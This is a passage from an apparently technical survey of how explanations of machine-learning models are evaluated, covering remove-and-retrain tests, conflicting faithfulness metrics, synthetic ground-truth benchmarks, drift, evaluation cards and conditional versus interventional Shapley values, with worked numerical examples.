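They also used three tabular datasets from OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares explanations with the known features of a simple model, such as a logistic regression. The benchmark uses Krishna and colleagues' six measures of agreement, so the three datasets gave 18 comparisons. In all 18, GOAR's scores correlated positively with the benchmark's (0.15 to 1.00) and ROAR's correlated negatively (−0.37 to −0.92). Explainers that scored well on ROAR therefore tended to score badly on the benchmark.

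The comparison may favour GOAR, though. The coefficients of a logistic regression point in the direction of its gradient, which is where its output changes fastest. GOAR moves inputs along the attribution, so it too should give high scores to explainers that return this direction. On real data, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently scored highest on GOAR. GOAR may give lower scores to explainers that divide up the output relative to a baseline, because they measure something different. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable when the goal is to rank individual pixels.

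### Keeping the important features instead

Cai and colleagues blame ROAR's surprising results on negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features that count strongly against the predicted class, which can be very informative, stay in the image until the end. For example, 50 photographs might contain stripes, 40 of them from class B and 10 from class A. Stripes are evidence for B, so they get high scores in the photographs of B and negative scores in those of A. ROAR therefore removes the stripes from the photographs of B but leaves them in those of A. This raises the chance that a striped photograph is from class A from 20% to 100%, and the retrained model learns this.

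Cai and colleagues suggest keeping the highest-scored features and removing the rest, so that a better explanation gives higher accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this and found that it barely distinguished between explainers. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. Squared scores avoid the problem with signed scores, they say, so including them made ROAR look better at distinguishing between explainers.

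They also propose a version that needs less computation. It freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the last layer, called the classification head. With a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training time, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the pixels.

| Pixels ranked by | ROAR (lower is better) | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | Keep and retrain the head (higher is better) |
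|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.3% | 63.3% | 19.1% |
| Gradient | 74.1% | 72.6% | 19.8% |
| SmoothGrad | 84.2% | 83.5% | 23.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 79.5% | 83.9% | 31.6% |

With SmoothGrad, a fully retrained network was about equally accurate whether it saw the tenth of the pixels with the highest scores or the tenth with the lowest. This could be because pixels with negative scores are informative, but it could also be due to the leak that Rong and colleagues found, since both sets of pixels form a pattern that may reveal the class. Such a leak makes an explainer look worse in ROAR but better in tests that keep the important pixels. Cai and colleagues use a constant filler, so the leak may account for part of the high scores in the third column. Training a network on their masks alone would show how large that part is.

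Freezing the hidden layers should reduce this problem, because the network can't learn new ways to use the shape of a mask. With these layers frozen, integrated gradients ranked first on all three small datasets. Cai and colleagues expected this result on theoretical grounds, so they treat it as support for the test. But on SwinT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did about as badly as choosing pixels at random, and they treat that as a failure of the explainer.

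They do offer a plausible reason for the failure. For $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the slopes are zero all along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, even though setting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. Something similar may happen inside SwinT. Still, a test can't provide independent evidence for an explainer if researchers accept the test because it ranks that explainer first.

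### What each test measures

The tests differ most when several features carry the same information, as is normal in photographs. Rong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. Suppose the pixels in a smooth patch nearly always have the same value, and a model uses only the centre one. A correct explanation names the centre pixel, and a wrong one names a neighbour. The table shows the result each test should give if it removes only the named pixel or, in the "keep" versions, everything else.

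| Test | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion with a constant filler | Output changes | No change | The fixed model's sensitivity, including its reaction to the filler |
| ROAR | No fall in accuracy | No fall in accuracy | Information left in the data |
| ROAD without retraining | Little change | No change | A mixture: the fixed model's response to what the neighbours can't replace |
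| GOAR | Little change | Little change | Information in the data along a direction |
| Keep and retrain | High accuracy | High accuracy | Information in the kept features |
| Keep and retrain the head | High accuracy | Chance | A mixture, mostly what the fixed hidden layers can use |

Only constant-filler deletion and head retraining clearly separate the two explanations. ROAR and full retraining can't, because a new model can learn to use any pixel in the patch. ROAD keeps the original model but fills the centre pixel with nearly its old value, and GOAR's diffusion model would probably restore the patch in a similar way.

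A hospital that wants to know whether its scan classifier relies on a watermark therefore needs a test that keeps the classifier fixed, and it should fill the removed area in several ways to see whether the result changes. A researcher who wants to know which parts of a scan carry information about a disease could use retraining, because it doesn't matter which of those parts any one classifier uses.

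## Whether an evaluation result holds for another test, dataset or model

When researchers report that one explainer beat another, they have usually run a few tests on a few models and datasets. A hospital that uses the result has a different model and different patients, and may want to know something the tests didn't measure. It may still rely on the result years later, when its patients and model have changed.

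### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Even on one input to one model, two tests of faithfulness can favour different explanations. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two such tests in 2020 for rationales, which are explanations that select part of the input, such as a few words, without scoring it. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the text $x$. Let $x^{\setminus R}$ be the text without the words in the rationale $R$, and let $x^{R}$ be the text with only those words. Then

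$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output falls when the selected words are deleted. A higher score is better because it suggests that the output depended on those words. Sufficiency measures how much the output falls when everything else is deleted, so a lower score is better because it suggests that the selected words are enough by themselves.

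Suppose a model outputs 0.9 for a text of three words, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It outputs 0.55 for $a$ alone, 0.2 for $c$ alone, 0.6 for $a$ and $b$, and 0.8 for $b$ and $c$. One explainer selects $a$ as its rationale and another selects $c$.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 |
| $c$ | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30 |

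The rationale $a$ does better on sufficiency and $c$ does better on comprehensiveness, without an error in either test. The word $a$ is strong evidence by itself, but the other two words can almost replace it. The model loses more when $c$ is removed than when $a$ is, even though $c$ is weak evidence by itself.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to feature attributions. It treats the scores $\phi$ as predictions of how far the output will fall when the input changes, and averages the squared error of those predictions over random changes $I$:

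$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

If the changes delete words, $\phi^\top I$ is the total score of the deleted words. In the example, deleting only $a$ lowers the output by 0.1 and deleting only $c$ lowers it by 0.3. If the test makes just these two deletions, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 have an infidelity of zero. Doubling the scores to 0.2 and 0.6 doesn't change the ranking of the words but raises infidelity to 0.05. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency wouldn't change, because they depend only on which words the explanation selects.

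Infidelity also depends on which deletions the experimenter chooses. If the test also deletes pairs of words, no set of scores can bring infidelity to zero. Deleting $b$ and $c$ lowers the output by 0.35, so $b$ would need a score of 0.05, but deleting $a$ and $b$ lowers it by 0.70, so $b$ would need a score of 0.60.

### Why the tests conflict

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their example, a model with four features produces an output of 20. Three explanations of this output give their highest scores to different pairs of features, and each measure ranks a different explanation first.

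| Two highest-scored features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict doesn't require a strange model.

They trace such conflicts to three choices that every test of this kind makes:

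- the comparison, meaning which altered inputs the experimenter runs
- the assessment, meaning which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, meaning how the experimenter combines the results

They rewrite eight existing measures in these terms. For example, comprehensiveness and an early form of the deletion test make the same assessment, how far the output falls, but differ in the comparison, because comprehensiveness removes a single set of features and the deletion test removes more and more. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both compare an explanation's scores with actual changes in output, but infidelity averages the squared errors while faithfulness correlation takes a correlation. Doubling every score can therefore make the infidelity result much worse without changing the correlation.

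Shanklin and colleagues argue that the conflicts arise because the metrics test different claims about the model, so more accurate measurement wouldn't remove them. A faithful explanation makes a true claim about the model, but a list of words doesn't specify which claim it makes. Selecting $c$ could mean that the prediction depends on $c$, which comprehensiveness tests, or that $c$ is enough to produce the prediction, which sufficiency tests. Somebody has to decide which claim is meant, and they think this decision should depend on how the explanation will be used.

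This is convincing for the eight measures, but partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. Their scheme includes only tests that compare the outputs of one fixed model, so it leaves out remove-and-retrain. It also can't settle a dispute with someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to match the network's internal computation, because that person rejects the standard all eight measures share.

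### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their approach to credit refusals, where the law partly defines the explanation's purpose. An American lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the reasons for a complex model's decision, and the bank later applied for a patent. Their method groups related features into factors, then uses a Shapley calculation to divide among them the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

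The notice is meant to tell the applicant why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, which favours a reference profile close to the approval threshold. One of the methods suggested in the guidance also supports this choice, because it compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

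Knowing the purpose of an explanation helps less when factors act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

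Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is also incomplete. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, correcting only one of two bad factors would leave the penalty in place, and the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open, and even with a legal text and a stated purpose, they could justify only part of the test.

### Which tests agree in practice

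A proof that two tests can conflict doesn't show how often they do. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) checked how closely 17 computed tests, nine of which measured faithfulness, agreed on the ranking of 13 explainers. They applied the explainers to four transformers that read documents, using eight datasets that covered three tasks: sorting documents by type, labelling the words on forms and receipts, and answering questions about a page.

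Five of the nine measures correlated strongly with each other: sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, two versions of the deletion test, and a related measure called faithfulness estimation. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with these, at about 0.5 to 0.65. A seventh measure was weakly related to only one of the others. Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any of them.

Saifullah and colleagues consider monotonicity and infidelity unreliable for these models, and the raw scores support this view. Monotonicity scores an explanation as either 0 or 1, and even slight noise in the model's response makes the score 0. Most of the scores were 0. Infidelity gave almost the same score to every explainer except two that use the transformer's attention weights. These results reflect the tests' poor ability to tell explainers apart, rather than some other useful quality that they measured.

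Sufficiency and the deletion test agree strongly in DocXEval, where the rankings come from scores averaged over many inputs. The two tests can still conflict on individual texts, as they do in the three-word example, so a bank that has to explain one refusal can't rely on the average.

The tests that agreed also used the same filler for missing input. Saifullah and colleagues chose one filler for text, one for image regions and so on, and used them in both the explainers and the tests. Among the faithfulness tests, only Infidelity differed, because it added random noise. Picard and colleagues had found that changing the filler changes the ranking of explainers, so tests with different fillers might have agreed less.

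This also affects the result that occlusion was the best explainer overall, because most of these tests nearly repeat occlusion's own calculation. Its lead held up fairly well across the three tasks, so it may carry over to other document transformers tested in the same way. The result is weaker evidence that occlusion would do best on a different kind of test.

Saifullah and colleagues compared explainers on 32 combinations of dataset and model, and many of the differences were still not statistically significant. They recommend testing on several datasets and models before choosing an explainer. A study with one dataset and one model would have much less chance of distinguishing a real difference from luck.

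Highly ranked explainers also didn't always rate the same features as important. Occlusion, integrated gradients and raw attention did best across all the criteria. But for a model that sorts scanned documents by type, up to 80% of the features that raw attention rated most important came from the page image, while integrated gradients assigned most of the importance to the text. A developer who wanted to know whether the model needed the image would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two they used.

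### Testing the tests themselves

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, borrow a check from psychological testing, following earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues. They treat each image as a judge that ranks the explainers, with the test's scores as its marks, and measure how far the judges agree. Their statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance in the same way as kappa,

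$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, so the ranking will probably hold for new images from the same dataset. An alpha near 0 means that the rankings are close to random, and an average over the dataset says little about the next image.

A useful test needs a high alpha, but a high alpha isn't enough. A test that always gave blurrier heat maps a better score would rank explainers consistently and still measure the wrong thing. To find out whether a test measures faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

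In 2022, Chan, Kong and Liang proposed "diagnosticity" for this purpose, which is how often a test gives a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one. They used random feature scores as the unfaithful explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extend the idea to explanations that language models write in words. Random words would be too easy to reject, so they change what the model believes:

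1. They edit a model in two ways, mostly by adding false facts to its prompt. One version holds that the singer Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
2. They ask whether Rihanna is a singer. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons.
3. They write an explanation to match each version. The explanation that mentions a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.
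4. They run a faithfulness test on one version with both explanations, and count a success if the faithful one gets the higher score.

The table gives results for five tests of reasoning that comes before an answer, on two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Choosing at random would succeed half the time. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

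| Test | Fact-checking (Qwen / Gemma) | Counting objects (Qwen / Gemma) | Multi-step questions (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Add mistakes to the reasoning | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Reword the reasoning | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
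| CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots was the best test of fact-checking explanations for Qwen and the worst for Gemma, where it did worse than chance, usually giving the unfaithful explanation the higher score. Validating this test on Qwen would therefore not have justified using it on Gemma. Rewording was the most consistent test, scoring above chance (0.50) on both models in all four tasks, but the difference was significant in only five of the eight cases. No test was significantly better than chance on multi-step questions.

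The method depends on the edits working. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the matching explanation than to the other one. The edited models nearly always did so in fact-checking, but did so less than half the time in the fourth task, which used analogies between capital cities. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 for Gemma on that task is hard to interpret because the explanation labelled as faithful may not have been faithful.

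Two other tests scored close to zero, but those scores overstate how badly they did. Both tests only pass or fail an explanation, and the scoring rule counts a tie as a failure. A test that passes both explanations every time therefore scores 0 instead of 0.50. It can't help anyone choose between the two, but it hasn't ranked the wrong one higher. Four of the tests in the table also have a pass-or-fail version, and on Qwen all four scored lower in that version.

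These results show that even a test that works well on one model needs to be checked again on another model. They concern written explanations, so they aren't direct evidence that tests of heat maps or SHAP scores fail.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

For feature attributions, researchers can build data in which they control every part of the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did this in 2023 with FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes. Each bird has a beak, eyes, feet, a tail, wings and a body, and the combination of parts determines its class. To find out how much the wings mattered to a prediction, the experimenter draws the same bird without wings and records the change in the model's output:

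$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here $S_j$ is the part and $g_j$ is its true importance. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is in-distribution for the model.

This importance describes the trained model, whereas some earlier benchmarks took the correct importance from the formula that generated the data. Other benchmarks tested whether an explanation changed with the task. One pasted objects onto background scenes and had models name either the object or the scene, since a faithful explanation should highlight different regions for each task.

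*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* extends FunnyBirds to three other types of data. It turns the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which leaves 47 classes because some birds had differed only in colour. It then turns each silhouette into a time series of up to 1,251 steps by following the outline and recording its distance from a central point. The tabular data, which are not based on the birds, have three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of three curves exceeds 0.6, and the true importance of a feature is the change in output when its value goes down by one step.

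The table gives each explainer's similarity to the true importances. Similarity is the sum, across features, of the smaller of the explainer's score and the true score, so identical sets of scores that sum to 1 have a similarity of 1. RISE covers random parts of the input and records the output, T-SHAP applies Shapley values to stretches of a time series, and LORE learns rules from examples close to the input. There are nine explainers, counting the two versions of T-SHAP separately.

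| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.39 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.42 | – |

Only LIME and Kernel SHAP were tested on all three types of data, and which did better depended on the type. Kernel SHAP was slightly ahead on silhouettes and tables but got almost nothing right on time series. The experimenters suggest this was because it treated each of the 1,251 time steps as a separate feature, although neighbouring steps depend strongly on one another. They also gave it only a small set of background examples to keep the computation manageable. T-SHAP, which scores whole stretches of time steps,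 did far better. Kernel SHAP's failure may therefore come from its settings rather than from Shapley values.

Even within one type of data, and with the true importances known, the ranking of methods depended on the measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes, but it scored 0.93 on a second measure, which tests how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant pixels. The gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 0.50 on that measure, about the same as a random map. LIME scores whole regions, and the software that draws them had already separated the bird from the background. LIME therefore identified the bird but divided the importance badly among its parts. The similarity scores also varied a lot from image to image. Integrated gradients averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so its small lead over LIME is a poor guide to which method will do better on a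 particular bird.

### How the benchmark's answer can favour an explainer

The gradient's score on the tabular data is near-perfect because the true importance there is the effect of a very small decrease in one feature, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. The other explainers compared the input with zero or with nearby examples, so they measured a different effect.

The toy model $3x_1 + x_2^2$ at $(2, 2)$ shows how much this matters. Lowering each feature by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.03 and 0.04, which gives importances of 0.43 and 0.57 when scaled to sum to 1. The gradient's scores of $(3, 4)$ match these almost perfectly. Integrated gradients from zero gives $(6, 4)$, or 0.6 and 0.4 after scaling, for a similarity of 0.83. If the benchmark had instead set each feature to zero, the output would have fallen by 6 and 4, giving integrated gradients a similarity of 1 and the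 gradient 0.83.

The framework's small steps remove the need to choose a baseline, but evaluators still have to choose the step size, and that choice affected which explainer ranked first.

Removing one part at a time also has the limit that made credit notices difficult. If a model can recognise a bird from either its beak or its tail, removing only one of them changes nothing, so the benchmark would give both an importance of zero. An explainer that divided the credit between them would lose points, even though many users would consider its answer better.

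### Whether synthetic results carry over to real models

No experiment on these benchmarks has shown that the best explainer on artificial birds will also be the best on hospital scans. Such an experiment would be hard to run because nobody knows the true importances for the scans. The framework comes with a recommendation to use its results alongside tests on real applications, not in place of them.

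Some change in the rankings is likely. The tabular benchmark has three features, which form only eight subsets, so Kernel SHAP can cover nearly all of them with a few samples. The document models in DocXEval have hundreds or thousands of features, and Kernel SHAP did badly on them with 200 samples. An explainer that does well on a small input can therefore fail on a larger one simply because its score estimates become inaccurate. Changing the data usually means changing the model too. The synthetic framework used an image network for silhouettes, a linear classifier on random pattern detectors for time series, and a small neural network for the table, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

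Failures on simple tests may generalise better than successes. If an explainer can't find the important part of a plain silhouette, with sensible settings and a question it was designed to answer, there is little reason to trust it on a scan. An explainer that passes this test may still fail when tissue overlaps, features are correlated and nobody fully understands the model.

Fresz and colleagues use a method closer to real conditions. They arrange four ordinary photographs in a square, two from one class and two from other classes, and apply an explainer to the model's output for the first class. Positive scores should fall on the two photographs of that class. If the first class is cats, and the explainer puts 6 units of positive score on the cat photographs and 2 on the others, its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Negative scores on the other photographs also count as correct, so the explainer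 can be evaluated with the usual measures for classifiers, such as sensitivity and specificity.

This method needs no artificial images, but its answer is only approximate because it assumes that the evidence for a class lies mainly in photographs of that class. One mosaic combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike. If the model finds some evidence for one breed in a picture of the other, a correct explanation will highlight that picture, which will lower its precision score.

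Tests also carry over poorly between kinds of explanation. Stefanowski notes that current measures depend heavily on the type of explanation and the task. Counterfactuals, for example, have their own measures, such as how few features they change and how realistic the result is. Improving a counterfactual on some of these measures can make it worse on others. A good score on these measures can't show whether a counterfactual is better than a heat map.

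### Contradictory findings in the literature

Conflicting results are common, and they are the first of five problems that Sokol and Vogt (2024) review in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* Studies have found that explanations help less than expected, have no effect, or make people worse at a task. Some experiments found similar problems with models that people can read directly. People found the formula of a linear model confusing, and the diagram of a decision tree misled them into thinking that the feature at the top was the most important.

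Sokol and Vogt blame much of the inconsistency on differences in setting, including the task, the study design and the users. They also point to the quality of the model being explained, which few studies take into account. A poor model can make a good explainer look bad, so a result from an accurate classifier may not apply to an inaccurate one.

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately, such as the algorithm that computes SHAP scores, the chart that displays them and the dialogue in which a user asks about them. Computed tests can check the algorithm, and studies with people can check the chart and the dialogue. Sokol and Vogt expect some results to hold in many settings and others to hold only in the original setting. A library of tested parts could then save developers from evaluating every new system from scratch.

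This would reduce the work needed for evaluation, but the parts may not be independent. A chart that works for five SHAP scores may fail for fifty, and heat maps can be harder to read when they cover the photograph. Sokol and Vogt also want to test combinations of parts and complete systems in use, which adds back some of the work.

### When the data change over time

Most evaluations treat the model and its data as fixed, but in many real systems both change as customers, diseases and sensors change. Machine learning researchers call this concept drift. Stefanowski writes that existing measures assess explanations at single points in time, even though an explanation that was accurate last year may now be out of date.

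An explanation can change with the data and still be correct. Suppose a lender's model adds 3 points for each unit of income, and an applicant's income is 2. If the average income in the comparison group is 1, SHAP gives the applicant's income a score of $3 \times (2 - 1) = 3$. If applicants' average income later rises to 3 and the lender updates the comparison group, the score becomes $3 \times (2 - 3) = -3$. Both scores are correct, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A test that rewards stable explanations would penalise this change.

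The lender can also make the opposite mistake by keeping the old comparison group. The score then stays at 3 and looks stable, although it now compares the applicant with a population that no longer exists. Caraker and colleagues also found that retraining with a new random seed can reverse the order of strongly correlated features. A changed explanation could therefore come from new data, a new model or the comparison group.

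Stefanowski's group has begun to measure such changes. With Karolczak, he explained groups of decision trees using prototypes, typical examples of each class, and compared the prototypes before and after the data changed. Their measures include how far the prototypes moved and how many examples would now belong to a different prototype. These measures helped detect drift in artificial and real data. With Stępka, he tracked counterfactuals for groups of similar cases and used changes in their direction to see where the model's decision boundary had moved.

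Both projects use explanations to study drift, but they don't establish whether the explanations stay faithful as the model changes, or whether the best explainer before a change is still the best afterwards. Stefanowski calls the evaluation of changing explanations one of the hardest open problems in the field.

### Evaluation cards

Researchers should at least report the setting if results depend this much on it. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of evaluation methods from 2021 to 2025 and found that papers often introduce a measure without naming the quality it is meant to capture, or report scores without the conditions under which they apply. Few papers check how sensitive a new measure is to its settings, few discuss conflicts with other measures, and many provide no code.

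Their proposal is a one-page card to accompany every new measure, similar to the "model cards" that developers publish with trained models. It has four sections:

- identity: the measure's name, the quality it targets, and whether it involves people
- scope: the kinds of model, data and explanation it covers, and its assumptions
- validation: available code, evidence that it works, known failures, and ways to get a high score without a better explanation
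- relationships: which measures it agrees or conflicts with, which one should take priority, and when not to use it

Gipiškis and Kurasova fill in an example card for the deletion test. They warn that the result depends on the filler that replaces deleted features and that correlated features can mislead. If the deletion and insertion tests conflict, they recommend giving priority to deletion when the user has to identify features that the model can't do without, as in a safety audit. Shanklin and colleagues want researchers to justify this kind of choice. The card has to include a reason, but not an assessment of whether the reason is good.

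The cards would take little effort to produce, but there is no evidence yet that they improve evaluations. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops and later having reviewers check for them. A card can also easily mislead readers. The example card presents a high deletion score as the good result, without noting that lower is better on the usual deletion score. A reader who followed it with standard software would choose the worse explainer.

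## What causal claim an explanation makes

An explanation can be right about a model and wrong about the world. When someone says that a feature mattered to a prediction, they may be making any of three claims:

- A claim about the model: changing the feature's value in the input would change the output.
- A claim about the data: the feature is statistically associated with the target, which is whatever the model has learned to predict.
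- A claim about the world: changing the feature in reality would change the outcome.

Much of the dispute over whether popular explainers are correct is really about which of these claims their scores ought to support.

### One blood test, three claims

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a simplified diabetes test in which the three claims come apart. A doctor measures patients' blood glucose, but the patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Their glucose $G$ follows

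$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, which averages 60, and $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients who have diabetes and 0 for the rest. $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose.

These numbers determine the best possible model. It computes the log-odds of diabetes (the logarithm of the probability of diabetes divided by the probability of no diabetes) as $0.4G - 0.16C - 43.73$. For a patient with a glucose reading of 125, the model estimates a 3% probability of diabetes with a breakfast of 60 and 96% with a breakfast of 20, because the smaller breakfast can't account for such a high reading.

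| Feature | Changing the input changes the output | Associated with diabetes | Changing it in reality changes who has diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Yes | No | No |

Glucose fails the last test because, in this equation, diabetes raises glucose, not the other way round. A patient who took a drug that lowered the glucose reading would still have diabetes. Carbohydrates pass only the test about the model.

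Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for data generated from this equation and found that large breakfasts got negative scores. Someone who read those scores as a claim about the world would conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

### Observing a value and setting it

Causal inference distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. A doctor who observes high glucose has some reason to suspect a large breakfast. If the doctor raises the patient's glucose with an injection, the new reading is not evidence about breakfast. Judea Pearl writes $do(G = g)$ for setting a variable $G$, here glucose, to the value $g$. In this example, the probability of a large breakfast given $G = g$ differs from its probability given $do(G = g)$.

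Shapley values depend on this distinction because they require the model's output when some features are missing. Let $S$ be the set of known features and $\bar{S}$ the missing ones. The usual ways to fill in the missing values are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

Conditional (or observational) Shapley values fill in missing features using only cases that share the known feature values. Interventional (or marginal) Shapley values fill them in from the whole dataset. The results are the same if the features are independent.

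Janzing and colleagues use the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, to show how the results can differ. The two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows the calculation for the input $(1, 1)$.

| | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average output, only $x_1 = 1$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only $x_2 = 1$ known | 1 | 1/2 |
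| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $x_1$** | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **Shapley value of $x_2$** | 1/4 | 0 |

The difference comes from the third row. Observing $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, so the conditional average rises to 1. Setting $x_2$ to 1 leaves $x_1$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the interventional average stays at 1/2. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the average by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. In the interventional version, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in both orders, so it gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0.

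The term "SHAP value" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional average is the right quantity, and that trying to bring it closer to the conditional average makes it worse.

### The arguments for conditional and interventional values

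The main argument for interventional values is that $x_2$ can't have influenced the output of a model that ignores it. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The real attributes may affect one another in unknown ways, but the numbers cause the program's output, so one can work out the effect of changing a number without knowing how the real attributes are related.

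Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, adds that conditional Shapley values treat correlation as causation. One could give $x_1$ all the credit if it caused $x_2$, for scores of $(1/2, 0)$, or give $x_2$ all the credit if it caused $x_1$, for scores of $(0, 1/2)$. The conditional scores are the average of these, $(1/4, 1/4)$, even if the two features have a common cause and neither causes the other.

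The argument for conditional values is that an auditor may be looking for indirect influence. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's neighbourhood, $x_1$, and not their race, $x_2$. Interventional values give race a score of zero, while conditional values give it a positive one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) mentions redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case of neighbourhood acting as a proxy for race.

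Kumar and colleagues nevertheless call the choice a catch-22. Conditional values require an estimate of how every subset of features is related to the rest, and they depend on which features the auditor includes. If someone adds another copy of $x_1$ to Janzing and colleagues' example, all three features get 1/6. The score of the only feature the model uses therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although the model hasn't changed. Two fairness audits of the same model could produce different results because only one included a redundant feature.

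Computing interventional values can require running the model on off-distribution inputs. If age and possession of a driving licence are both features, the explainer may run the model on a ten-year-old with a licence. The third row of the table requires the model's output on $(0, 1)$, which never occurs in the data. Suppose a second model matches the first on every other input but outputs 3 on $(0, 1)$. The two models give the same output on every input that occurs in the data, but the interventional scores at $(1, 1)$ change from $(1/2, 0)$ to $(-1/4, 3/4)$, while the conditional scores stay the same.

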